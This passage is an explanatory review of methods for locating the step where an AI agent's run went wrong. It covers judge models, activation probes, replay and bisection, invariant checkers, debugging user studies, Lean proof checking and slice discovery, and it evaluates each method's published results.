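1. Gemini 3 Flash received runs together with the correct step labels and wrote an explanation for each label. The researchers kept only explanations whose verdicts matched the labels, and trained Scout to imitate them on 1,904 runs.
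2. Scout wrote four analyses of its own for each run. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the ones that earned the highest rewards.

The reward is difficult to design because more than 90% of the steps in the training data are correct. A reward for getting every label right would almost always be zero on a long run. A reward that averaged the accuracy on correct steps and the accuracy on wrong steps would give 0.5 to a model that called everything correct. The researchers multiplied the two instead. For a failed run, the reward is

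r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × V,

where R_c is the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, R_i is the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong, and V is 1 if its verdict on the whole run is right and 0 otherwise. For a correct run, the product is replaced by 1 if Scout labels every step correct and by 0 if it doesn't.

Take a failed run of 30 steps, 4 of them wrong. If Scout catches 2 of the wrong steps, leaves 24 of the 26 correct ones alone and gets the verdict right, it earns

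0.7 × (24/26) × (2/4) + 0.3 ≈ 0.62.

Scout gets no reward if it calls every step correct, because R_i and V are both zero, and only the 0.3 for the verdict if it calls every step wrong. The verdict term matters early in training, when Scout may not yet catch any wrong steps and the product would be zero for all four analyses.

This reward treats all wrong steps alike. Scout would earn the same 0.62 for catching the last two mistakes as for catching the first two, although a reviewer looking for where the run first went wrong would much prefer the first two.

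Rahman and colleagues state that Scout locates first mistakes better than the leading models, but they give no exact-match figure for it. Their published numbers are for a different use, in which an agent attempts each task several times and Scout chooses the attempt it judges most likely to be right. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of terminal tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of software tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing from the same attempts, reached 84.3% and 75.8%. These results show that a small specialized model can beat a much larger general one at recognizing a successful run, but they are only indirect evidence that it can find the step where a run went wrong. Scout was also trained on the same kinds of tasks, which may account for part of its advantage.

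### Why hints tend to land too late

A mistake can be less noticeable than its consequences. In one Who&When run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page, then spent the next steps trying to recover. The click looks harmless in the log, but the failed recovery attempts look like errors. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang et al., 2026) calls this downstream contamination. A judge that scores each step separately will tend to pick a step that is too late.

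Irrelevant text is another difficulty in coding runs. For *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) collected 102 failed coding runs, which averaged 52 steps. About three quarters of the text was tool output, such as file listings. Their system hides any tool output that contains neither a code change nor a word such as "error" or "fail". It then uses the failed test to guess which phase of the work went wrong, and gives the log to a model that can open the hidden passages. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system located the decisive error in 52.0% of the runs, compared with 30.4% for the best earlier methods and 24.5% for reading the whole log at once.

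Showing the judge a correct solution improved the simpler methods' scores but lowered TrajAudit's from 52.0% to 49.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a correct solution draws attention to the code the agent changed, so the judge misses earlier errors in planning or exploration. The drop amounts to only three runs, which is weak evidence by itself, but the explanation fits the rest of their data. In 41% of the runs, the decisive error came while the agent was still working out which part of the code to change. If an agent picks the wrong file and then edits it flawlessly, comparing the edit with the correct solution shows that the two differ, but not why the agent chose that file.

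Finding the origin is also hard when one agent instructs another. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team of agents that planned a trip. At step 73, the agent in charge of accommodation began recording nightly prices as totals for two nights. A later step that looked like a careful review corrected the budget for food and activities but left the accommodation price unchanged.

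Their method, RCTA, is meant to trace such errors back to their source. It summarizes the log in segments, uses the summaries to choose suspicious steps, and retrieves the original text of those steps. For each step, it then looks up the most recent instruction the agent had received, if the log contains one. RCTA attributes the error to the instruction if the instruction already contained it, and otherwise to the agent that carried out the instruction.

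Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues look for the origin in a model's internal activity. Their method, SOAP, works as follows:

1. An open-weight model reads a failed run, and SOAP averages the model's hidden states over each step to get one list of numbers per step.
2. SOAP does the same for a collection of other failed runs and finds the main patterns of variation among their steps. Ordinary steps far outnumber faulty ones, so these patterns mostly reflect ordinary behaviour.
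3. A step gets a high error score if it matches a selected group of these patterns poorly.
4. SOAP passes part of each later step's score back to the earlier steps it depends on. It estimates this dependence from the model's attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on each earlier passage as it processes a later one.

The final score of step i is

S(i) + γ × B(i),

where S(i) is its own error score, B(i) is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how strongly they draw on step i, and γ sets the strength of the correction.

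Suppose an agent enters a wrong search term (score 2), reads the results (score 1), and then tries again and gets an error message (score 3). The retry looks worst when each step is judged separately. Suppose also that the reading step draws entirely on the search, while the retry draws 80% on the search and 20% on the reading. For the search, B is (1 × 1 + 0.8 × 3) / 1.8, or about 1.9. With γ = 0.6, its final score is about 3.1. The reading step gets 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.8, and the retry stays at 3 because nothing follows it. SOAP therefore picks the search, which now has the highest score.

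Using a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP found the decisive error in 47.6% of the short Who&When logs and 34.5% of the long ones. The next best method with the same model reached 39.7% and 21.8%. Passing scores back accounted for 8 percentage points of SOAP's result on short logs but only about 1 point on long ones, even though one would expect consequences to accumulate most in long logs.

SOAP's main attraction is that its reference runs need no step labels. Developers can often tell automatically that a run failed, but finding the step where it went wrong takes an expert. The method still needs some step labels, however, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labels from a separate fifth of the runs to choose the group of patterns and other settings. This choice matters, since before any scores were passed back, the selected group gave 39.2% on the short logs, compared with 12.7% for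 the strongest patterns.

### Can a model locate an error without saying so?

A judge could answer poorly because it has no information about where the error is, or because it has the information and doesn't use it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations on seven small open-weight models. They trained a probe to pick out the decisive error from a model's hidden state at the end of each step. On the short Who&When logs, the probe for Qwen 7B was right 47.6% of the time, while the model itself was right 14.3% of the time with the best of three prompts. On the long logs, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%. The other models showed similar gaps.

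The researchers then tried to make the models use this information. They found attention heads, small components that select which earlier text to draw on, that often focused on the faulty step. They also found heads that strongly influenced the model's answer, and fed the first group's selection into the second. This "grafting" raised Qwen 7B's accuracy from 14.3% to 30.2% on short logs but only from 7.1% to 10.7% on long ones. Some other models gained more on the long logs.

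Zheng and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the models locate the error internally but don't report it. The probe learned from labelled examples, whereas the prompts gave the model none, so part of the gap in scores may come from what the probe learned in training. It could have learned, for instance, that errors usually come early in the short logs or that a certain kind of agent is often at fault. Testing a probe that receives only the step number and the agent's name would show how much of the score such patterns explain. Grafting is better evidence because it changes the model's own answer, but it also used labelled runs to choose the heads.

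A reviewer with access to a large model may do just as well by asking it to find the error. On the same short logs, GPT-5.6 Terra located the error in 52.4% of runs when prompted, slightly more than the best probe on a small model.

### Newer models and longer runs

Zheng and colleagues tested five commercial models from 2026 on Who&When. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of the short logs and 25% to 39% of the long ones. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs, so one long log is worth almost 4 percentage points. Even so, the improvement over GPT-4o's best result on long logs, 8.8%, is too large to be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues write that the commercial models only modestly outperform much smaller ones on long logs. The best small model reached 18% with the most favourable of three prompts, so "modestly" describes the lead of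 the weakest commercial model, at 25%, better than that of the strongest, at 39%.

Scores from different collections are comparable only if the model has to find the same kind of step in each. In the collections below, that step is roughly the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake responsible for the failure. The table therefore leaves out Traverse, where the target is the first mistake, and the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, where it is the point of no return.

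| Collection | Average steps | Best result from a plain prompt | Best result from a special method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short logs | 9 | 52% | 48% |
| Customer-service runs from Qi and colleagues | 29 | 53% | 53% |
| Who&When, long logs | 52 | 39% | 34% |
| Coding runs from Wang and colleagues | 52 | 25% | 56% |
| Coding runs from Qi and colleagues | 120 | 17% | 24% |
| LongRCA Bench, sample of 200 runs | about 160 | 17% | 32% |

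The two columns of results often come from different models, so they don't show how much a method helps a given model. For Who&When, the plain-prompt results come from the newest commercial models, while the special-method results come from older or smaller ones.

Errors are generally harder to locate in longer runs, but length isn't the only reason. The longest runs also involve different tasks, and accuracy on LongRCA Bench doesn't fall steadily with length. Special methods seem to help most when there is a lot of text to read. On LongRCA Bench, one such method, RCTA, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 17.0% to 30.0% and Kimi K3's from 11.0% to 31.5%. On the customer-service runs, the best special method hardly improved on the best plain prompt.

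The labels become less certain in long runs. When two people labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step in 40.3% of cases, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements. A model that gets about 30% of the final labels right may therefore be closer to human performance than it seems, although nobody scored individual people against the final labels in the same way.

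Naming the responsible agent is also less impressive than it seems. On the full LongRCA Bench, always naming the role most often at fault in each group of tasks would be right 40.3% of the time. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge, RCTA was right 51.1% of the time, but the five other methods were right only 19% to 28% of the time.

Better logs can help as much as a better method. Chen and colleagues gave judges either the full record of a run, including what each agent had been shown, or only the agents' outputs. When given the correct answer to the task, their agent-based judge found the faulty step 30% of the time with full records and 17% with outputs only. Letting the judge rerun parts of the task to check its diagnosis raised the 30% to 33%.

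It's less clear how much an accurate location helps an agent repair its work. Qi and colleagues diagnosed failed runs and let the agent try again with the diagnosis. Across three sets of tasks, the average success rate rose from 78.1% to 88.9% with their method, TrajDebug, and to 87.3% when a model read the log and wrote feedback. Some of the gain may come from having a second try, since they didn't compare against a retry without a diagnosis. The two methods differed more when the agent had to apply lessons from old failures to new tasks. TrajDebug raised success by 5.7 points on average and the simple feedback by 0.3, but these tests were small.

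### Failures without a single origin

Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in 588 of the failures they analysed, or about 43%. The share was 50% for software, 43% for computer use and 28% for science. They describe these failures as building up gradually over several weak decisions.

The evidence for that description is thin. The paper's counts imply that the annotators labelled every step of these runs as correct, so the labels don't show which decisions were weak. Some runs may have failed for other reasons, such as a step limit, a mistake the annotators overlooked, or a test for something the task never mentioned. When Wang and colleagues assembled their coding runs, they removed 48 out of 412 because of such tests.

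These runs also affect the 84.1% figure for failures that end on a correct-looking step, because a run with no wrong step always ends on a correct one. If that figure covers all failed runs, as its definition implies, the share among runs with a marked mistake is about 72%. Even at that rate, the end of a log is a poor place to look for the mistake.

Most tests of error localization leave such failures out or force an answer. Traverse scores the location only for runs with a marked mistake. Wang and colleagues kept only the 102 of their 364 runs that had exactly one failing test, which may be one reason their scores are so high. Who&When's annotators had to name one culprit for every run. The published accuracies therefore describe failures that had an answer or were assigned one.

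A reviewer has to deal with all the failed runs, including those with no first mistake to find. If 57 out of 100 failed runs have a first mistake and a judge finds 30% of those, the reviewer gets the right step in about 17 runs. In the 43 runs without a first mistake, any step the judge names would mislead the reviewer. The judge can't avoid this by answering that there was no mistake, because in Traverse that answer also means that the run succeeded. It would need a third option for failed runs that no single step explains. It could then point the reviewer to a longer stretch of the run, or to the requirement that the result doesn't meet.

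## What carries over from software debugging?

Most of the judges in the previous section read the log of a single run. Programmers debugging software also run the program again with other inputs, compare failures with successes, and check values as it runs. Researchers have automated much of this work under the name *fault localization*, and several of their techniques have counterparts for AI agents. The techniques usually assume that a program does the same thing given the same input, that it consists of fixed lines of code, and that running it again does no harm. Agents break these assumptions because their choices are partly random, they write their steps in ordinary language, and some of their actions, such as sending an email, are unsafe to repeat.

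### Comparing failing and passing runs

Code that runs mostly when a program fails is more likely to contain the bug than code that runs just as often when the program works. To use this idea, a programmer needs some tests that fail, some that pass, and a record of which lines each test ran. A formula then gives every line a suspicion score. In the widely used Ochiai formula, the score is

score = f / √(F × (f + p)),

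where f is the number of failing runs that include the line, p is the number of passing runs that include it, and F is the total number of failing runs.

Suppose 4 runs fail and 6 pass. A line that ran in all 4 failures and 1 pass scores 4 / √(4 × 5), or about 0.89. A line that ran in all 10 runs scores 4 / √(4 × 10), or about 0.63. The programmer reads the lines from highest score to lowest.

A developer could likewise run the hotel agent from the first section ten times. If the agent records Swiss francs as euros in all 4 failures and in one success, where the final check caught the mistake, that step scores 0.89. The agent opens the price list in every run, so that step scores 0.63. But unlike a line of code, the same step can look different from run to run. The agent may write "200 euros a room" in one run and "rate: 200 (EUR)" in the next. A person or, more likely, another model first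 has to decide which steps count as the same, and mistakes in this grouping change the scores.

A consequence of a mistake can also score higher than the mistake itself. If the client complains about the wrong sum and the agent apologizes in all 4 failed runs and no others, the apology scores 4 / √(4 × 4) = 1, which puts it above the currency mistake. The method also needs both successful and failed runs, because if an agent fails all ten runs, every step that occurs in all ten scores 1.

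### Narrowing down what changed

Bisection finds the change that broke a previously working program. Say there are 64 changes between the last good version and the current bad one. The programmer tests the middle version, keeps the half in which the failure must have started, and repeats, finding the change in six tests. The method works only if the failure, once introduced, persists in every later version.

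Delta debugging, which the computer scientist Andreas Zeller developed, also handles failures that need a combination of changes. It leaves out some of the changes and discards them if the program still fails. Suppose a failure needs both the third and sixth of eight changes. Bisection would report only change 6, because the failure first appears when change 6 joins change 3. Neither half of the changes causes the failure alone, so delta debugging tries leaving out quarters. The program still fails without changes 1 and 2, so it discards them. It keeps 3 and 4, because the failure disappears without them. After discarding 7 and 8, then 4, then 5, it is left with 3 and 6. The same procedure can shrink a long input that crashes a program to the few characters that cause the crash.

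With agents, it is natural to shrink the starting material, such as the instructions and documents. But each test must be repeated many times, because an agent that succeeds 30% of the time whatever the developer removes will make almost a third of irrelevant removals look like fixes if each is tested only once. Steps are even harder to remove than documents. Removing step 2 of the hotel run, for example, would leave a record containing a price from a list that the agent never opened. It is simpler to keep the run intact up to some step and let the agent continue from there.

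### Restarting the agent from a chosen step

In replay, a developer restores the situation after step t, lets the agent finish the task many times, and records how often it succeeds. If the agent succeeds in 60% of reruns from just before a step but only 10% from just after it, that step probably caused the failure. Unlike the repair tests in the first section, replay doesn't require anyone to write a corrected step, because the agent tries its own alternatives in the reruns from before the step.

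Testing all 64 steps of a run with 20 reruns each takes 1,280 reruns. Each rerun goes from the tested step to the end of the task, so the total work is about that of 640 full runs. Bisecting takes six rounds of 20, or about 120 reruns. The halving method from the previous section narrows the search in the same way, but it relies on a model's guess from the text about which half contains the mistake, whereas bisecting uses measured success rates.

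Bisection works well when the error causes a large drop in the success rate of reruns. Suppose the rate drops from 60% to 10%, and the developer treats a step as still sound if at least 7 of 20 reruns succeed. Each decision is then wrong less than 1% of the time, and all six decisions in a search are right at least 96% of the time. If the rate drops from 60% to only 40% and the cut-off is 10 successes, the developer misjudges a sound step 13% of the time and a damaged one 24% of the time. A search that tests three sound steps and three damaged ones then gets all six right only about 29% of the time.

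More reruns reduce this noise, but they don't help if the chance of success falls and then recovers. Suppose the agent deletes a file at step 30, restores it at step 35, and makes the mistake that ruins the run at step 50. The first test, at step 32, shows a low success rate, so the search moves to the first half and ends at step 30, even though the agent later repaired that mistake. Testing every step would reveal both drops. Bisection also returns a single step when the chance of success declines gradually and no single step is to blame. If Rahman and colleagues are right that about 43% of failed runs have no single turning point, this will happen often.

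Merck (2025), in *Locating Reasoning Errors with Active Sampling*, uses a more flexible search for errors in a model's written reasoning. The method assumes that the chance of success is p₁ before some sentence and p₂ from that sentence on. It first treats every sentence as equally likely to be the turning point, then updates these probabilities after each rerun. Each new rerun starts from the sentence expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. An unlucky rerun therefore shifts the estimate instead of permanently ruling out half of the text.

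Merck tried this on ten wrong solutions to mathematics problems, using a collection that already contained 100 reruns from every sentence. The search needed only about 100 reruns per solution, roughly a hundredth of the full number. In the clearest case, a model counting how often the digit 4 appears wrote that the last digits of 481 to 488 run from 1 to 8 and concluded that none of them is a 4. The search located exactly this sentence. Merck had developed the method on that problem, however, so this result isn't an independent test. The method also assumes a single error with little chance of recovery, and it can't report that there is no turning point.

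A written solution is easy to restart because it consists only of text. To restart an agent, the developer also has to restore files, accounts and web pages. Saved copies of these can be incomplete, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found when their restored copies departed from the original runs, and restoring a copy cannot undo an email the agent has already sent. Replay is therefore most practical for coding agents in an isolated environment and much less practical for agents that deal with customers.

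### Tracing a wrong value back

Program slicing starts from a wrong value and works backwards. The basic version, described in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011), collects every statement that could affect a given variable at a given point. If the variable has a wrong value, the faulty statement must be in that set, and the programmer can ignore everything else. Dynamic slicing includes only the statements that affected the value in one execution, so the set is smaller. Slicing needs only the program's code or a record of one execution, with no passing runs for comparison.

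In the hotel run, the sum in the email came from the draft at step 6. The draft took it from step 5, which multiplied the 40 guests from step 3 by the 200-euro price from step 4. That price came from the list at step 2. The slice excludes step 1 because the agent replaced the 14 before using it. This helps, but the slice still contains five of the eight steps. Parnin and Orso describe the same problem in software, where even reduced slices are often fairly large and programmers rarely use them. The slice also excludes the careless check at step 7 because it didn't change the number, so a reviewer who wants to know why nobody caught the mistake would have to look outside the slice.

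The larger difficulty is that an agent's dependencies are uncertain. In a program, the code determines which values a statement uses. A language model processes the whole record before each step, so any earlier sentence might have influenced the next action, and a strict slice would include everything that came before. SOAP and RCTA, two methods from the previous section, approximate the dependencies with attention weights and with the latest instruction to an agent. These estimates can help overseers decide where to look first, but they can't rule out the remaining steps the way a program slice can.

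### Conditions that should always hold

An invariant is a condition that must be true whenever a program reaches a certain point, for example that an account's balance equals its deposits minus its withdrawals. If the condition fails, the program can stop there and report the line. Someone has to state the condition first, and the check finds only mistakes that break it. In the hotel run, the rule "a recorded price has the same currency as its source" would fail at step 4, but the rule "the total is the number of guests times the price" would hold, because 40 times 200 is 8,000.

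Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, had a language model write such conditions for agents. Their system, AgentRx, works as follows:

1. It converts the log of a failed run into a common format.
2. It writes general constraints from the descriptions of the agent's tools and, where there is one, the company's policy. It adds specific constraints from the task and from what has happened so far in the run.
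3. Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then be true. Ordinary code checks the exact assertions, and a language model checks those that depend on meaning.
4. Every violation goes into a log with the step number, the constraint and the evidence.
5. A judge reads the run and this log, along with a checklist of yes-or-no questions about types of failure. It picks the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure.

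In one run, a shopping agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a constraint that counted the options in the shop's data and compared the total with the agent's figure. The log entry shows both numbers, so the reviewer can check the hint without trusting the judge.

The judge may disregard reported violations, which is necessary because small error rates add up. If a run has 60 steps, ten constraints apply at each step, and the checker wrongly reports a violation in 1% of checks, the log will contain about six false entries.

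To test the system, Barke and colleagues spent 62.5 hours labelling 170 failed runs. In each run they marked the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover, which is close to the decisive error. The table shows how often a GPT-5 judge found exactly that step. "Full log and checklist" is one fixed version of AgentRx, while "best version" is whichever variant did best on each group of runs.

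| Runs | Number | Median steps | Judge alone | Full log and checklist | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop customer service | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 35.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed runs from earlier collections | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

Barke and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 75% over an adapted version of the Who&When method. This figure uses the best version of AgentRx for each group, which favours AgentRx because they chose that version using the same runs. Compared with the same judge without the added evidence, the fixed version raises accuracy over all 170 runs from about 49% to 54%. Most of this gain comes from two of the four groups. On cloud incidents, the best version used the checklist without the violation log and got about one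 more run right than the judge alone.

On the web and file tasks, the benefit is larger than the count of exact matches suggests. The average distance between the judge's answer and the labelled step fell from 22.5 steps to 12.4, although a reviewer who starts 12 steps from the error still has a lot to read. A cheaper version, which writes all its constraints at once, costs about 18 cents per run, compared with 5 cents for the judge alone.

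A true violation can still mislead the judge. In one run, the coordinating agent planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it hadn't. The most obvious violation came much later, at step 51, when a content filter blocked the agent. The judge chose the block as the error, though it was a symptom of the earlier mistake.

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, combine invariants with a form of slicing. Their system, AgentScope, turns a run into a graph whose nodes are steps and whose links show which steps depend on which. A language model labels each step with its purpose, the action taken and the information used. AgentScope then checks for ten types of failure, such as stopping too early or repeating steps without reason. The conditions have a fixed logical form, but a language model evaluates some of their terms, so Bi and colleagues call them *neural invariants*.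 One is violated if

there is an action whose tool or content does not fit the purpose of the reasoning step before it.

A model determines what "fit" means in each case. AgentScope keeps every violation it finds as a candidate, and its last stage picks the one that best explains the bad outcome.

Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope on Who&When and on AgentErrata, their own collection of 303 runs. They built AgentErrata by inserting errors into successful runs. The table shows how often each method found the exact step where the error occurred without seeing the correct solution. The "simple prompt" column gives the better result from two methods by Zhang and colleagues, one that reads the whole log at once and one that reads it step by step.

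| Model | Runs | Simple prompt | AgentScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Seeded errors | 8.9% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | Who&When, long logs | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | Seeded errors | 3.3% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | Who&When, short logs | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | Who&When, long logs | 24.1% | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Who&When, long logs | 15.5% | 25.9% |

AgentScope's large lead on the seeded errors is weak evidence for everyday use, because the errors came from the same list of ten failure types as the invariants. On Who&When, it helped the older GPT-4o but not GPT-5.1. If a hint within three steps is counted as correct, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the long logs was 44.8% with the simple step-by-step prompt and 29.3% with AgentScope. Bi and colleagues explain that AgentScope's last stage looks for the failure with the most impact, so it often chose a later step in the same chain of errors, while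 the labels generally mark the first mistake. If that is right, as seems plausible, the last stage needs to match what the reviewer is looking for, because pointing to the most damaging step gives little help to a reviewer who wants the origin.

### Did ranked suspects help programmers?

For decades, researchers mostly judged fault-localization tools by how high they ranked the faulty line. Parnin and Orso tested whether such a ranking helps people. In their main experiment, 24 graduate students had up to 30 minutes to fix each of two bugs. One was in a version of Tetris, where square blocks rose when the player rotated them. The other was in NanoXML, a library that reads structured documents. One group had a ranked list of suspicious lines for the Tetris bug, and the other group had a list for the NanoXML bug. Clicking an entry opened the code at that line. The rankings came from Tarantula,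 which, like Ochiai, compares failing and passing runs.

| Bug | Average time with the list | Average time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 12 min 42 s | 14 min 14 s |
| NanoXML | 20 min 16 s | 22 min 30 s |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Among the ten students who fixed both bugs, those with the list fixed the Tetris bug in 8 min 51 s, compared with 14 min 28 s for those without it. This difference was significant, but the researchers selected this group after seeing who had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of all the students would be.

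The position of the faulty line in the list didn't seem to matter either. In a test with ten more students, Parnin and Orso moved the Tetris fault from position 7 down to 35 for half of them, and the NanoXML fault from 83 up to 16. Neither change had a significant effect. But with five students in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

Click records show that the students didn't work down the list in order, but skipped around looking for lines that fitted their own theory of the bug. Four of the students with the demoted Tetris fault found it through a higher-ranked line in the same function. Of the ten students in the main experiment who clicked on the faulty line, only one then stopped using the list. The other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average. The list had located the error for them without explaining it, and they either didn't recognize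 the fault or didn't yet understand it.

The list may also have helped students avoid superficial patches. Some students without it removed the visible failure but left the underlying fault in place. None of those who used the list to fix the fault proposed such a patch.

A later study by Xie and colleagues, which used Ochiai, was more negative and concluded that such tools could slightly weaken programmers' ability to find faults. Xia, Bao and colleagues, in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful* (2016), objected that the earlier experiments had used students and either small or toy programs. They recruited 36 professionals and gave each of them four of 16 real bugs from large open-source projects. Two of the three groups had a list of ten suspicious lines. The results were far more positive:

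| Group | Bugs fixed | Average time for a successful fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fault among the first five lines | 98% | 11.4 min |
| Fault in positions six to ten | 94% | 16.4 min |
| No list | 77% | 26.5 min |

However, Xia and colleagues didn't use a real tool to make these lists. They put the faulty line in the desired range and filled the other positions with random lines that had run during the tests. The wrong lines in a real tool's list are often more plausible, because they run in the same failures as the fault, and a real tool may not include the fault in its first ten lines. The experiment therefore shows that a very good list helps a lot, but not that existing tools produce one.

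The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. In the first, the NanoXML fault was 83rd on the list, and several students gave up on the list after too many false leads. In the second, the fault was always in the top ten, but the professionals still had limited patience. Three quarters of them checked the first five lines in order, but only a third also checked the sixth. For agent runs, this suggests that a few good hints are more useful than a ranking of every step. Given the accuracy of the judges in the previous section, reviewers of long runs are probably closer to the students' situation than to the professionals'.

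Better explanations might help too. Parnin and Orso's participants asked for the values the program had computed at each line and the reason a line was on the list. The evidence in AgentRx's log meets the second request, although Barke and colleagues didn't test whether it helps reviewers. *Enlightened Debugging* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), which Orso co-wrote, describes a more interactive tool, Enlighten, that uses the programmer's feedback during the search instead of a single fixed ranking.

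### Checkers that report the failing line

Some tools locate errors without ranking. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the computer, checks that the program follows the rules of its language and reports a line where it doesn't. If the hotel's price list supplied amounts of type "francs" and the agent passed one to a field of type "euros", such a check would reject step 4 immediately. It would miss the error if the agent typed the number in as euros. The reported line can also come after the origin of the error, as when a missing bracket near the top of a file causes an error message at the bottom.

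Proof checkers apply the same idea to mathematics. In Lean, the most popular one among mathematicians, a person or a model writes a statement and its proof in a programming language. A small component called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. When one doesn't, Lean reports an error at that place in the proof. A wrong sign that invalidates an argument would normally produce such an error, because the next formula wouldn't follow.

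In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of AI-written mathematics on 372 problems and withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The three withdrawn manuscripts did not include any.

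This is very weak evidence that a proof checker would have caught the error. There was only one sign error, and 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a randomly chosen manuscript would more likely than not have had none. How Lean works is a better reason to expect it to catch a wrong sign. Retraction Watch notes that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. Comparing all the corrected manuscripts with and without Lean code would be more informative than looking at the three withdrawals.

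A successful check applies only to the statement in the code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes from the same post, Xena estimates that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code did. For example, OpenAI presents one paper as a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. For such a paper, the check verifies only part of the argument. The reviewer has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the paper's claim, then read whatever the code doesn't cover. When the statement and the claim match, the reviewer can make that comparison instead of searching the whole proof.

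The checker can also have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Lean developer Breitner (2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, often with AI's help. Lean's developers responded by encouraging independent checkers, of which there are now 36. Breitner wrote one that has been formally proved correct, and mathematicians used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

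Until recently, writing Lean code took so much work that few mathematicians did it for their own papers. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model do so. That makes precise error localization available for much more of mathematics, but most agents' tasks have no formal statement to check against. For the hotel run, a proof checker could confirm that 40 times 200 is 8,000, but someone would still have to specify that the 200 must be in euros and connect that requirement to the price list.

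## Can machine-learning tools show which inputs, data or internal features are at fault?

Most of the tools described so far look for the fault in one answer, one run or one program. When a model keeps making the same kind of mistake, its developer may also want to know which inputs trigger it, which training examples caused it, or which part of the model's internal activity produces it. Researchers have separate tools for each question. If the hotel agent from the first section often mistakes Swiss francs for euros, the answers might be price lists that give the currency only in a footnote, 4,000 training examples that treat every price as euros, and an internal feature that responds to European cities.

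### Which kinds of input

A model that does well on average can still do badly on a particular group of inputs, called a slice. If the inputs carry labels, such as the language of a text, a developer can compare error rates between groups. Slice discovery searches for unlabeled groups of similar inputs on which the model often fails.

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, described an early method. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to give similar inputs similar hidden states in their final layer:

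1. Run the model on a dataset. For each input i, record the final hidden state xᵢ and the loss ℓᵢ, a number that is higher the worse the model's prediction was.
2. Choose a centre μ and a sharpness τ for the "spotlight". Each input gets the weight kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0), which is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 further away.
3. Adjust μ and τ to make the weighted average loss, Σkᵢℓᵢ / Σkᵢ, as high as possible while the total weight Σkᵢ stays above a minimum S. The search starts with a spotlight that covers the whole dataset and gradually lets it shrink.
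4. To find another slice, reduce each loss to (1 − kᵢ / max k) × ℓᵢ and repeat the search.

Suppose a spotlight covers three inputs with weights 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and losses 3, 2 and 2. The weighted average loss is (3 + 1 + 1) / 2 = 2.5. For the next search, the three losses are reduced to 0, 1 and 1, so the new spotlight moves elsewhere. Without the minimum size S, the spotlight would shrink to the single worst input. The researchers set S to 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data.

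On a model that classifies product reviews as positive or negative, the first spotlight found reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative because it was trained on English text. On a model that guesses gender from photos, one spotlight found faces in profile. Sorting by loss alone was much less informative, because the reviews with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled and the model had classified them correctly.

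A slice is just a group of examples, and someone still has to work out what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people do this correctly. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photos and asked them to describe where an object-recognition model does badly. The groups came from two slice-discovery tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, or were random samples of the model's errors. The researchers then collected photos that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photos of the same object in general.

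By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Three people saw each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices from the two tools.

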